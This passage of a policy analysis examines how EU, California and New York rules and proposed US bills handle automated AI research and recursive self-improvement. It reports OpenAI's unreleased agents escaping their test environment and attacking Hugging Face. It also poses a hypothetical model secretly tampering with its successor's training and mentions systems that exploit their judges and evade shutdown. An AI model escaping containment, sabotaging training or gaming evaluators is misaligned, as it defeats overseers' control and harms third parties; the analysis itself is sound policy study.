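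OpenAI may have made part of this standard legally binding on itself in California. It uses one document for both regimes, so its SB 53 framework includes a commitment to keep that document "state-of-the-art". SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI violates the act if it lets the document fall behind the field. A court might find the commitment too vague to enforce. California's legislature did not impose such a standard itself, and OpenAI would have avoided the question by writing a separate document for each regime.

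### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capabilities. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities.

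OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

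A dispute over an AI research threshold would probably be harder to resolve. The terms "substantially accelerating" and "superhuman" are at least as open to interpretation as the wording on autonomy, and a developer could make OpenAI's defence in good faith and be right. The company would also hold most of the evidence.

The case also shows that whether a threshold is legally binding can depend on which document the developer names as its framework. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and the defence that Nolan reports concerned its meaning, not whether it was binding. Less than four months later, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. If the Midas Project was right about the earlier document, OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement were legally binding in February but ceased to be in May.

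In September the Midas Project made a second allegation about OpenAI, that it had released the Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 itself requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments (Goodwin, 2025, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*). The second allegation is closer to automated AI R&D than the first, because loss of control is the only risk under which OpenAI's legal framework mentions self-improvement. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI considered its models' research ability.

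California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July 2026 incident in which the company's unreleased models escaped their test environment (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

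Older, general laws against misleading the public could make a voluntary threshold matter in court. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If a court accepts that an untrue assurance about safety is an unfair business practice, the same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised a threshold for AI research and then ignored it, whichever document contained it. A group of other states' attorneys general has also told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. But these laws do not require a company to have a threshold, and a policy full of "may" and "aim to" contains few assurances that could prove untrue.

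### Does the law discourage developers from writing more?

A company that must obey everything in its framework has a reason to put less in it. Davis Polk calls the duty to comply "an additional source of compliance risk", and a cautious lawyer would respond by moving anything the law does not require into another document. Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices fit this explanation, since both leave AI research out of their frameworks even though they consider it important. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its advice to governments, lists automated R&D as a separate item. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" five days after the company published a legal framework with no tier for AI research.

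OpenAI may have more innocent reasons for keeping two documents. It says its voluntary policy is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on the computing thresholds in the law. A company has good reason not to experiment with definitions in a document that a court may have to interpret. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also gives developers little reason to think a threshold for AI research belongs in the legal document.

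The law has not led companies to publish less overall. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. This suggests that the law mainly affects how precise the frameworks are. A company gains little by omitting a subject if it can cover that subject in terms too loose to break. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular level. Its newer document does not do this for loss of control.

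However, a precise threshold restricts a developer less than it might seem, because the developer can change it and has 30 days to explain why. Anthropic argued before SB 53 took effect that the law would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary RSP. It did so openly and gave its reasons, roughly as SB 53 would have required if the promise had been in its legal framework. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it ultimately rests on trust. If the threshold were in the legal framework, Anthropic could still change it, but would have to follow it until then, and the state could penalise it for failing to do so.

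Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard. He said a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. In the EU, the AI Office can use a signatory's voluntary policy to hold it to a higher standard. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for self-improvement and the framework it gives the AI Office does not, the Office can ask how the weaker document could be state of the art when the company had already written a stronger one.

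## Whether treating AI research as loss of control leaves risks uncovered

Under the EU's Code, the ability to automate AI research matters mainly as a possible cause of loss of control. The nearest category in the California and New York laws is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Both categories depend on whether people can still command a model. Four invented cases show which dangers they cover:

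- Case A: an obedient model makes its developer's research five times as fast, and safeguards fall behind.
- Case B: a model that does research secretly tampers with the training of its successor.
- Case C: a thief steals a model's weights and gives a rival the same research ability.
- Case D: faster research gives one developer a lasting lead over competitors and governments.

A threshold is "required" here if the law makes a developer set one for a given danger. It is "permitted" if the developer can place the danger in a category that needs thresholds but can also defend leaving the danger out. It is "absent" if the danger falls outside every such category, though a developer could still adopt a threshold voluntarily.

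The results depend on the law applying to the model, which is disputed in the EU for models that a company never releases. Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, argues in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that models used only for internal AI research fall outside it. If he is right, all four cases could occur without the Code applying.

### Case A: an obedient model speeds up research

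An obedient model does not fit the Code's definition of loss of control, because its developer can direct it and shut it down at any time. The definition concerns control over a model and does not cover control over a research programme. A developer's staff could have the ability to stop all their agents and still have little idea what the next model will be able to do.

Case A can turn into loss of control if people stop following the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. It also notes that when Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a task, a person must have approved the result but need not have understood it. A signatory could reasonably conclude that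 people in this position no longer direct the model reliably. Another could answer that these people still give the instructions and the model carries them out.

A signatory could also treat the acceleration as a separate systemic risk. The Code's list of risk characteristics includes rapid materialisation, "potentially outpacing mitigations", which almost describes case A. But a characteristic only describes a risk, so the signatory would still have to name the harm that arrives so quickly. The Code therefore allows signatories to set a threshold for case A but does not require them to.

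The California and New York laws have no such threshold. A model that does AI research obediently is not helping with a weapon, committing a crime unsupervised or escaping control, which are the risks these laws cover. The laws would apply once a later model approached a threshold for one of those risks, but their timetable suits slower progress. California requires a developer to review its framework once a year. If capabilities improved five times as fast, a year would bring five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Even the six months between the Code's updates for the most capable models on the market would bring two and a half years' worth.

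### Case B: a model tampers with its successor

Tampering fits loss of control much better. The research model is deceiving the people who direct it, and the successor may not do what they want. The Code's definition refers to "a model", so losing control of either one meets it, and its list of causes includes misalignment, deception and autonomously improving AI models. Every signatory must have a capability tier, and therefore a threshold, for loss of control.

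The signatory still chooses which ability the tier measures. For this case, a tier based on the ability to deceive monitors would be more useful than one based on research skill, because a model doesn't have to be an excellent researcher to corrupt a training dataset. Samwald and colleagues also define "insider threats" to include hostile operations by AI models. A signatory's security measures must protect against insiders, so the signatory has to consider its own research agent a possible attacker, at least where the agent might gain unauthorised access or copy the weights.

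Both state laws list evasion of control as one of three kinds of dangerous conduct. A framework with no threshold for it would be hard to defend, so in practice the laws require one. California also requires frameworks to address the risk that models get around oversight during internal use, a provision that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects with growing concern about AI systems evading safety controls. It is less certain that a model secretly altering its successor counts as evasion, or that a developer could foresee a catastrophe from tampering it has not noticed.

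### Case C: a rival steals the weights

The Code's definition of loss of control does not specify which humans must be able to direct a model or shut it down. A signatory could therefore count theft as loss of control, because the original developer cannot shut down the stolen copy. This reading is strained, because the thief still controls the copy and can shut it down.

The Code deals with theft more directly through its security commitment. Each signatory must define the attackers it protects its models against, taking into account the models' current and expected capabilities. These attackers must include outside groups roughly as strong as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access. A state-backed rival could spend far more, but the signatory must plan for one only if it expects one to attack. The commitment exempts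 models that are less capable than a model anyone can download, but a leading developer's best research model would not qualify.

The Code therefore requires protection but only permits a threshold for research ability. This matters because security is the main specific safeguard that OpenAI's voluntary policy attaches to its first threshold for AI research. A signatory without such a threshold has no set point at which better research ability requires stronger security.

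California's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from storing a model, according to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). Weak security could therefore create a catastrophic risk if a thief might use the weights to make a nerve agent. But the definition does not list using stolen weights for AI research. Nor has a stolen model evaded control, because the thief is now its user. Developers in California and New York must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but neither state's law sets a threshold tied to research ability.

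California might not learn of the theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A rival that used the model for research would cause neither. The Code would require a signatory to report the breach to the AI Office within days.

### Case D: one developer gains a lasting lead

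In case D, the danger is that one company has a model far better than anyone else's and remains in control of it. Case D therefore fits the loss-of-control category even worse than case A, where control may at least weaken as people lose track of the research.

A signatory to the Code can also identify concentration of power as a systemic risk, separate from loss of control, and set tiers or other criteria for it. The Code permits such a threshold but does not require one, because the signatory could conclude that the risk is not systemic.

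Neither state law covers the risk that one company gains a large lead in AI. Both count deaths, serious injuries and property damage, but not a fall in competitors' share prices. If a government could no longer supervise a company because its own experts were years behind, that would not count as harm under either law. In case A, faster research eventually produces a model that reaches a threshold for weapons or hacking, but in case D no later threshold measures the company's lead.

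### How the laws treat the four cases

| Case | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: obedient model, research five times as fast | Permitted | Absent | Absent |
| B: model tampers with its successor | Required for loss of control, but the signatory chooses the ability it measures | Required in practice for evading control; tampering may count | Same as SB 53, though the regulator could clarify whether tampering counts |
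| C: stolen weights give a rival the same ability | Permitted for research ability; protection against theft required | Absent for research ability; framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Same as SB 53 |
| D: one developer gains a lasting lead | Permitted, most easily as concentration of power | Absent | Absent |

IFP divides the serious risks of automated AI R&D into three groups: new abilities that favour attackers before defenders can respond (case A), loss of control (case B), and concentration of power (case D). The first and third do not fit naturally under loss of control, so the gaps extend beyond unusual examples. The laws are best prepared for loss of control, although there is little direct evidence so far that a model would corrupt its successor. For case A, by contrast, developers already report heavy use of AI in research, and METR estimates that one of them is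 improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Reasons to keep AI research within existing categories

One argument for leaving the laws as they are is that AI research can lead to harm but is not itself a harm. On this view, the law should name the deaths and attacks to be prevented, and developers should work out which abilities could lead to them. The Code's drafters stated a similar principle when they dropped their separate category. California's legislators made a comparable choice in SB 53, where one of the amendments that narrowed the bill merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", according to a State Assembly analysis.

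Capability thresholds always measure a means to harm rather than harm itself. A model's knowledge of virology harms nobody until someone uses it, and developers set thresholds for it because waiting for an attack would be too late. The ability to do AI research is further from harm, since someone must first build a better model and then misuse it or lose control of it. That extra step is a good reason to attach milder consequences to a research threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold out.

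A more practical objection is that a separate threshold could burden ordinary research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement would apply to an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or to an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology also tries to separate routine development from true self-improvement.

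Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Even so, researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that a more concrete red line would be further from the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a similar problem at an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions included repairing cyber vulnerabilities, deeply understanding how to align advanced AI, and making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured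 a much stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured an AI that controlled factories and robots, or one whose thinking people could not follow at all.

These objections are strong against a red line at which research must stop, but weaker against a threshold that triggers better security, closer monitoring or a report to a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use such thresholds, and reaching Anthropic's does not by itself halt development. The state laws' tests for computing power and revenue would also spare universities and small companies. A badly chosen measure could still do damage. For example, a rule based on the share of code that AI writes would apply to companies that use AI only for routine programming.

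The last argument for the present approach is that broad duties can cover a new danger without a new category. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, took this view of the state laws in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026. He reads the laws' references to internal use and loss of control as a "vague but nonetheless clear nod" to one kind of risk from automated research. He opposes detailed safety standards for now because he doubts officials could design good ones and expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible.

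Writing earlier for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier regulation should cover large developers as organisations, not their individual models or uses. That approach would suit automated AI R&D in one respect, because the pace of research is a property of a company and is awkward to regulate through thresholds for single models.

Ball's reading of the state laws, however, covers case B and little else. He also points out that nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, which limits any broad duty. He compares this to requiring companies to publish accounts without having auditors. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. At that rate, the smallest developer that the state laws treat as large would pay about $500,000 a year, though checking AI research could cost far more than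 checking accounts. Ball advises organisations that work on such verification and holds a small stake in an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea. His criticism is still sound, because if a duty is broad and no outsider verifies compliance, the developer in effect decides whether it covers AI research.

### How much time a separate threshold would gain

Supporters of a separate threshold for AI research worry that later thresholds will leave too little time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a developer expects to reach its next threshold for biological weapons in 18 months, and the necessary safeguards take six months to build. At the current pace, it can wait a year before starting. If progress becomes five times as fast, it will reach the threshold in 3.6 months. Even if it starts immediately, the safeguards will be 2.4 months late. If the developer had reached a threshold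 for AI research first, that could have prompted it to start sooner.

A developer could reply that AI will also speed up work on safeguards. If that work went five times as fast, the safeguards would take 1.2 months and be ready in time. Case A is therefore dangerous only to the extent that work on safeguards speeds up less than work on capabilities.

Some defences will almost certainly lag behind the capabilities that automated research produces. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's essay on self-improvement, which says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Research agents also cannot remove the time it takes to test a vaccine on people or get every hospital to update its software. The same bottlenecks may slow some of the harms, but an attacker with an engineered virus does not have to run a clinical trial. Inside a company, automated research is likely to favour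 capabilities over safety, because capability gains are usually easier to score automatically.

Conitzer also doubts that developers can solve the problem by handing safety research to AI. If they automated all alignment research, building the system to do it would be the last alignment research people did themselves. They would have to get it right without a clear idea of what might go wrong afterwards. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

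Faster AI research also undermines outside checks. In Ball's most cautious scenario, automated research leads to noticeably better models every one to two months, compared with every three to four months when he wrote. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic. At the faster rate, a company would produce one or two better models during an assessment that long.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also criticizes SB 53 for having no emergency response. It warns that standards, verification and transparency may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers in such a fast-moving field. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, says the threat from automated AI R&D is "time-sensitive" enough that Congress should act decisively.

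A separate threshold would help only if developers reached it early enough, and that depends on what it measures. In a comment under Ball's essay, a member of the AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion, estimated the overall speed-up from AI at less than 50%. The group expected a dramatic acceleration only around the time of full automation. If that forecast is right, a threshold based on pace might give almost no warning. Developers would reach a threshold based on what models can do, such as the work of a junior researcher, sooner, but the danger would still be uncertain then.

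### Who has to name a level in advance

Setting a threshold also commits a developer before it has a reason to ignore a risk. Papadatos and CSET both count this among the Code's main advances. The Code does not require signatories to make such a commitment for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their models do and how often people intervene, but neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits. The two companies' voluntary policies contain thresholds for AI research, but these use other measures.

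Agreeing on a level in advance could also make compromise easier. IFP notes that some disputes over slowing automated research stem from different predictions about how far it will go. Someone who thinks a fivefold acceleration is impossible loses little by agreeing now on what a company should do if it happens. IFP does not argue that present automation justifies intervention.

Choosing the number is harder. Papadatos would like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as they do in aviation, where the US standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but he concedes that AI risk management is too immature for uniform limits on every risk. Legislatures don't have the decades of flights and accidents that aviation regulators had, because no developer has yet fully automated AI research. A legislature that fixed a number today would mostly be guessing, so it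 would do better to require developers to set and justify their own.

Another option is to measure people's understanding rather than models' ability. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company has to pause releases that depend on the work until they can. A sample would be enough to detect a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

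Such audits would work well for the part of case A that overlaps with loss of control, and a signatory could adopt them under the Code's existing category. They would not slow down a company whose staff understood everything and still worked five times as fast. They also would not address case D, in which the leading developer may understand its research perfectly.

### Doubts that research will accelerate

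Some sceptics reject the premise of cases A and D, that automation will make progress much faster. Salvaggio argues that a self-improving loop needs varied input, but AI agents are usually copies of the same model and, left to themselves, may converge on the same ideas. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that models can train themselves successfully where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but results degrade elsewhere.

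The evidence on pace is mixed. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, and that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic, which weakens the sceptics' case, but this finding covers one company and well-specified tasks. In a small test, Conitzer got an AI system to train a small language model from scratch with a single request. When he asked for improvements, it tried many and apparently made some progress. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the steps on its own, but not that it can find radically new ideas.

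Whether these doubts are a reason not to regulate depends on how much harm a rule would do if the sceptics were right. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the general dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice: acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and write that California will still need to respond to recursive self-improvement.

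A threshold based on the pace of progress would cost developers little if progress never accelerated, because none would reach it. A threshold based on ability could be reached without any acceleration, if a model did nearly all of a company's research but progress was no faster. The company would then pay for safeguards against an acceleration that had not happened. Doubt that progress will accelerate is therefore a good argument against attaching expensive safeguards to an early ability-based threshold, but a weak one against requiring developers to choose a threshold and report when they reach it.

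It also has little bearing on case B, since a model could tamper with its successor whether research is fast or slow. Some of the sceptics' evidence strengthens the case for oversight. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, and that systems which reward themselves learn to exploit their judges. A company that relied on such work could build flawed models without noticing, even if its research progressed slowly.

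Conitzer accepts that the loop may fizzle out, but fears that if the AI argues that a process is safe, people will let it continue even after they have stopped understanding it. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems in decisions they know well, and he expects researchers to find it much harder to overrule an AI that is better at their job than they are.

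## Proposals to regulate automated AI research directly

In the second half of 2026, American lawmakers began proposing rules for automated AI research itself. Some bills would require developers to disclose how much of their research is automated, others would limit that automation, and the strictest would ban it, at least temporarily. None had become law by December 8, 2026.

The bills differ in what they count as self-improvement. An AI agent might, for example, spend the night tuning the code that will train its developer's next model, trying 200 changes and keeping one that makes training 5% faster. An engineer then reads the change in the morning and approves it. Leading developers already do some of their research in roughly this way. A rule that covers the agent would affect them immediately, but one that excludes it might not affect them until people had largely stopped taking part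 in the research.

### A request from AI company staff

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Rep. George Whitesides' office. People who disagree about whether to slow down could still support this request, because a government could build the tools without ever using them.

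Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, call their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act a direct response to the statement. The bill would measure automated AI R&D in the United States but would not slow it down or create an international effort, so it covers only a small part of what the signers wanted. The sponsors argue that measurement has to come first because Washington is "essentially flying blind" about how fast developers are handing research to AI. They also point out that no federal agency had advance warning of the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment.

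### Disclosure as a condition of federal testing

The federal government already tests some models before release, under agreements with their developers. The tests are the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 10180, would forbid NIST's director to sign such an agreement with a frontier developer unless it met two conditions:

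- The developer must disclose, if the director asks, how far AI helped to "facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model under test. The director could request any figure the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of this use took place "without human review", and the method behind the estimate.
- The test must examine whether the model can itself do AI research and development autonomously.

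NIST would also have to assess trends in these abilities.

The first condition would cover some models that a company never releases. If the company used an internal research model to help build a product, it would have to describe that use on request, even though NIST would never test the internal model. NIST could also learn of it before the product's release, whereas the EU's AI Office usually has to wait for the Model Report. But if the company never released a product built with the model's help, NIST would run no pre-deployment test, so the company would not have to disclose anything.

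The bill's main weakness is that it binds NIST but not developers. A company that did not want to share its figures could decline the agreement, and the government would then lose the safety test as well as the disclosure. The bill contains no penalties and sets no level of automation that would require action. It also lets each company use its own measures. If Anthropic reported the share of research that Claude leads and OpenAI reported agent-workdays, NIST would have no common scale to compare them. The estimate of unreviewed work would be the most useful item, because neither company's headline figure measures it directly.

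PRIA's online bill tracker lists the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* as introduced, with Harrigan as its only cosponsor and no recorded votes. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Caps on computing power

California's proposals are considerably stricter. On December 7, the first day of the new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services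 would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

These companies would also publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, and independent evaluators would check the reports. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would divide that use into reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

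Under the California bills, the Office of Emergency Services could take further measures if it found that AI was advancing at a pace that threatened security or developers' control of their systems. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), it could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, delay the internal use of new models, and require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. In *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz expects that the state could even set absolute limits on how far capabilities advance.

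Accounts of the bill differ on how much of this would happen automatically. The first Focal News article presents the cap as automatic. According to Data Governance Signal, any limit the office set would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. A standing cap would bind the five labs from the first day, while a power that depends on findings might go unused for years, and a company could challenge the findings in court.

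A constant cap on a share of computing power also leaves room for the capped research to grow. Under a 30% cap, a company that triples its total computing power in a year can triple the amount it uses for the capped work. If its algorithms also become three times as efficient, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, that work has nine times as much effective computing power behind it. To keep that effective computing power level, the state would have to lower the cap to 3.3% by the end of the year, through quarterly steps of about 17%, 10% and 6%. A constant cap would mainly restrain a company that had planned to raise the share.

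The waiting period instead limits how often a company can use a new model to help train the next one. If the company must wait two months each time, it can complete at most six generations a year, however productive its AI researchers are. An evaluator could check this more easily from access logs than from computing accounts. It is difficult, however, to decide what counts as a new model. If every small update restarts the waiting period, a company could not promptly fix a fault in its research agent. But if only a new pre-training run restarts it, the company could greatly improve the agent through further training without ever having to wait.

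### Making self-improvement a catastrophic risk

Assembly Bill 1, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day, would do more than SB 27 to close the gap in California's thresholds. Mowshowitz describes it as a tougher version of SB 53 that treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also place evaluators inside companies and lower the training compute threshold for models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure the EU uses.

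SB 53 ties a large developer's thresholds to the definition of catastrophic risk. If AB 1 keeps that link, a developer would have to define a threshold for recursive self-improvement and could no longer argue that AI research is too remote from the listed harms. OpenAI, for example, would probably have to move some version of its self-improvement thresholds from its voluntary policy into its legal framework, where the state could penalise the company for ignoring them. Developers might still choose the level themselves, so a company could set its first threshold at the full replacement of human researchers, as Amazon has done.

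AB 1's lower cutoff would cover some efficiently trained successors that SB 53 would miss. If progress doubled in speed and made training nine times as efficient in a year, a model as capable as one at SB 53's cutoff today would fall below that cutoff but just within AB 1's. After another few months at that rate, an equally capable model would fall below AB 1's cutoff too.

Evaluators inside companies could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic shared with METR but would not let METR publish. State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed another bill, which would have outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development. The bill is part of a package that would also ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

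### Pauses and bans

McNerney's package also includes a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. This appears to be the bill that Mowshowitz lists as SB 11 and calls an outright moratorium. SB 27 would instead let research continue within limits.

In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna planned a similar ban in his Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary he shared with CNBC in September (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), the bill would prohibit recursively self-improving models, and models that change their main goals or their containment and shutdown controls without human involvement. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. That agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license the training and release of their models, and receive reports from auditors stationed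 inside every frontier lab.

Khanna's plan would also impose criminal penalties on employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging, and on anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. These penalties address a real concern, since California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models. But companies sometimes remove safeguards during testing, for example to measure what a model could do without them, so the agency would have to define permitted tests carefully.

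In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would cover systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow human governments and, according to Common Dreams, systems able to subvert shutdown commands. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets federal safety rules. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

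Sanders's ban depends on what a system can do, and his pause would apply to advanced development in general. Neither requires proof that AI did the research, which avoids the difficulty of defining self-improvement. But this makes the rule far broader, since the pause would also stop teams whose members wrote all their code themselves.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
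|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | A developer signs an agreement for federal testing | Disclose AI's part in building the model on request; undergo a test of the model's research ability | NIST, through the terms of the agreement | Introduced in August; no recorded votes |
| SB 27, California | A developer is one of the five fastest-moving labs; further limits depend on official findings | Publish monthly computing reports; stay under a cap; wait before using new models internally | Office of Emergency Services, with independent evaluators | Introduced December 7 |
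| AB 1, California | A developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations | Follow a stricter SB 53 that treats self-improvement as a catastrophic risk | State of California, with evaluators inside companies | Introduced December 7 |
| McNerney's pause, California | A developer works on recursive self-improvement | Stop temporarily | State of California | Introduced December 7 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A model recursively self-improves, or changes its own goals or controls | Stop until safeguards exist and an agency approves | New federal agency; criminal penalties | Planned; Khanna shared a summary in September |
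| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system is superintelligent; the pause covers advanced AI generally | Never build the first; pause the second until Congress acts | New cabinet-level department | Introduced in September |

### The training-code example

H.R. 10180 clearly covers the agent that tuned the training code overnight, because the agent's work helped "facilitate" development of the next model. "Facilitate" is broad enough to include a tool that only completes an engineer's sentences. That breadth does little harm in this bill, since at most the company could have to describe what the agent did.

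The phrase "without human review" is harder to apply. The engineer read the change that the agent kept, but not the 199 it discarded or its reasons for preferring one. The company's estimate would include none of this work if it counts approved code as reviewed, but nearly all of it if it counts the experiments. The bill's third item would help because NIST could ask how the company made its estimate and see which method it used.

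SB 27 would cap recursive self-improvement, which two Focal News reports describe differently. One describes it as AI systems building more capable successors, which would cover the agent because it has a part in that work. The other describes it as AI improving itself "without human intervention", which would exclude the agent because of the engineer's approval. The monthly reports would not raise this problem, since the 200 trial runs belong under research and development whether a person or an agent started them.

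Khanna's ban would apply to models that recursively self-improve, but the agent has changed the code that will train a different model rather than changing itself. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and in a criminal statute the answer would determine which models are banned. A ban limited to models that rewrite themselves would not cover the way developers actually build successors, while a ban on any model that helps build the next one would apply to most of the models that leading developers use today. The ban on changing "core objectives" and shutdown controls is much clearer, and the agent would not violate it because it only makes training faster.

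McNerney's pause raises the same question. It is also unclear whether that pause would stop the use of such an agent or only the development of better ones. Under Sanders's bill, the agent itself would be lawful unless it was superintelligent, but the bill's pause could stop the training run that the agent's code was meant for.

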